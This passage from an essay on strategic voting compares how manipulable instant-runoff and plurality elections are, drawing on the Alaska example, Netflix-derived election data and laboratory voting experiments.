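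Alaska shows how taking ballots at face value can mislead a researcher. Suppose 2,582 of Palin's supporters had actually moved Begich to first place to stop Peltola. Palin would then have been eliminated by one vote, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. The researcher would call Begich the sincere winner, although Peltola would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. The researcher would also find that two Peltola supporters could elect Peltola by voting for Palin, which would eliminate Begich instead. The election would still count as manipulable, but Peltola's supporters would look like the potential manipulators.

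One solution is to use preferences that people reported for another purpose. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, derived several million elections from Netflix ratings. They argued that Netflix users have an incentive to report their real preferences, unlike people who answer random surveys. PrefLib's *Netflix Prize Data* provides about 200 of these elections, with three or four films each.

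Elections derived from ratings can far outnumber all the others in a study. Brandt, Geist and Strobel, in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, had 314 usable elections from PrefLib and 11 million from Netflix. The Netflix elections are also far from independent, because fewer than half a million users supplied all the ratings.

### Voters who don't manipulate like the model

Even with realistic and sincere ballots, an experiment on manipulation needs some assumption about what voters know and do. Walsh assumes that the manipulator knows every other vote. He defends this partly by noting that if manipulation is hard with full information, it is also hard with less. That justifies the assumption in proofs of hardness, but Walsh's experiments mostly found manipulation easy, and manipulation that is easy with full information may be hard or impossible without it.

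The coalitional manipulability rate rests on a similar assumption, since it counts any plan that works, however complicated. It is easier to imagine all the coalition's members casting the same ballot, or each putting the new candidate first and the current winner last without changing the order of the others. Under plurality, these two simple plans work whenever any plan does. But in more than three quarters of the FairVote profiles where IRV is manipulable, neither works. Simple plans therefore succeed against IRV in fewer than 1% of all the profiles, so counting only realistic manipulations seems to increase IRV's advantage over plurality.

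Laboratory experiments can test whether people would try even the simple plans. In a 2010 study by Van der Straeten and colleagues, subjects with single-peaked preferences voted under several rules. A model of fully strategic voters predicted their ballots very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly under the two-round system, where subjects seemed to rely on simple rules of thumb. Under IRV, they tended to vote sincerely, apparently because the strategic calculations were too demanding.

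If voters in real elections behave as laboratory subjects do, a comparison that assumes they are equally skilled at strategic voting under every rule will understate how much more of it occurs under plurality than under IRV. But laboratory subjects have to work out their own strategies, and real voters may not have to. Australian parties hand out cards that tell their supporters how to rank the candidates, and a party could do the difficult calculation itself and print the resulting ranking on the card.
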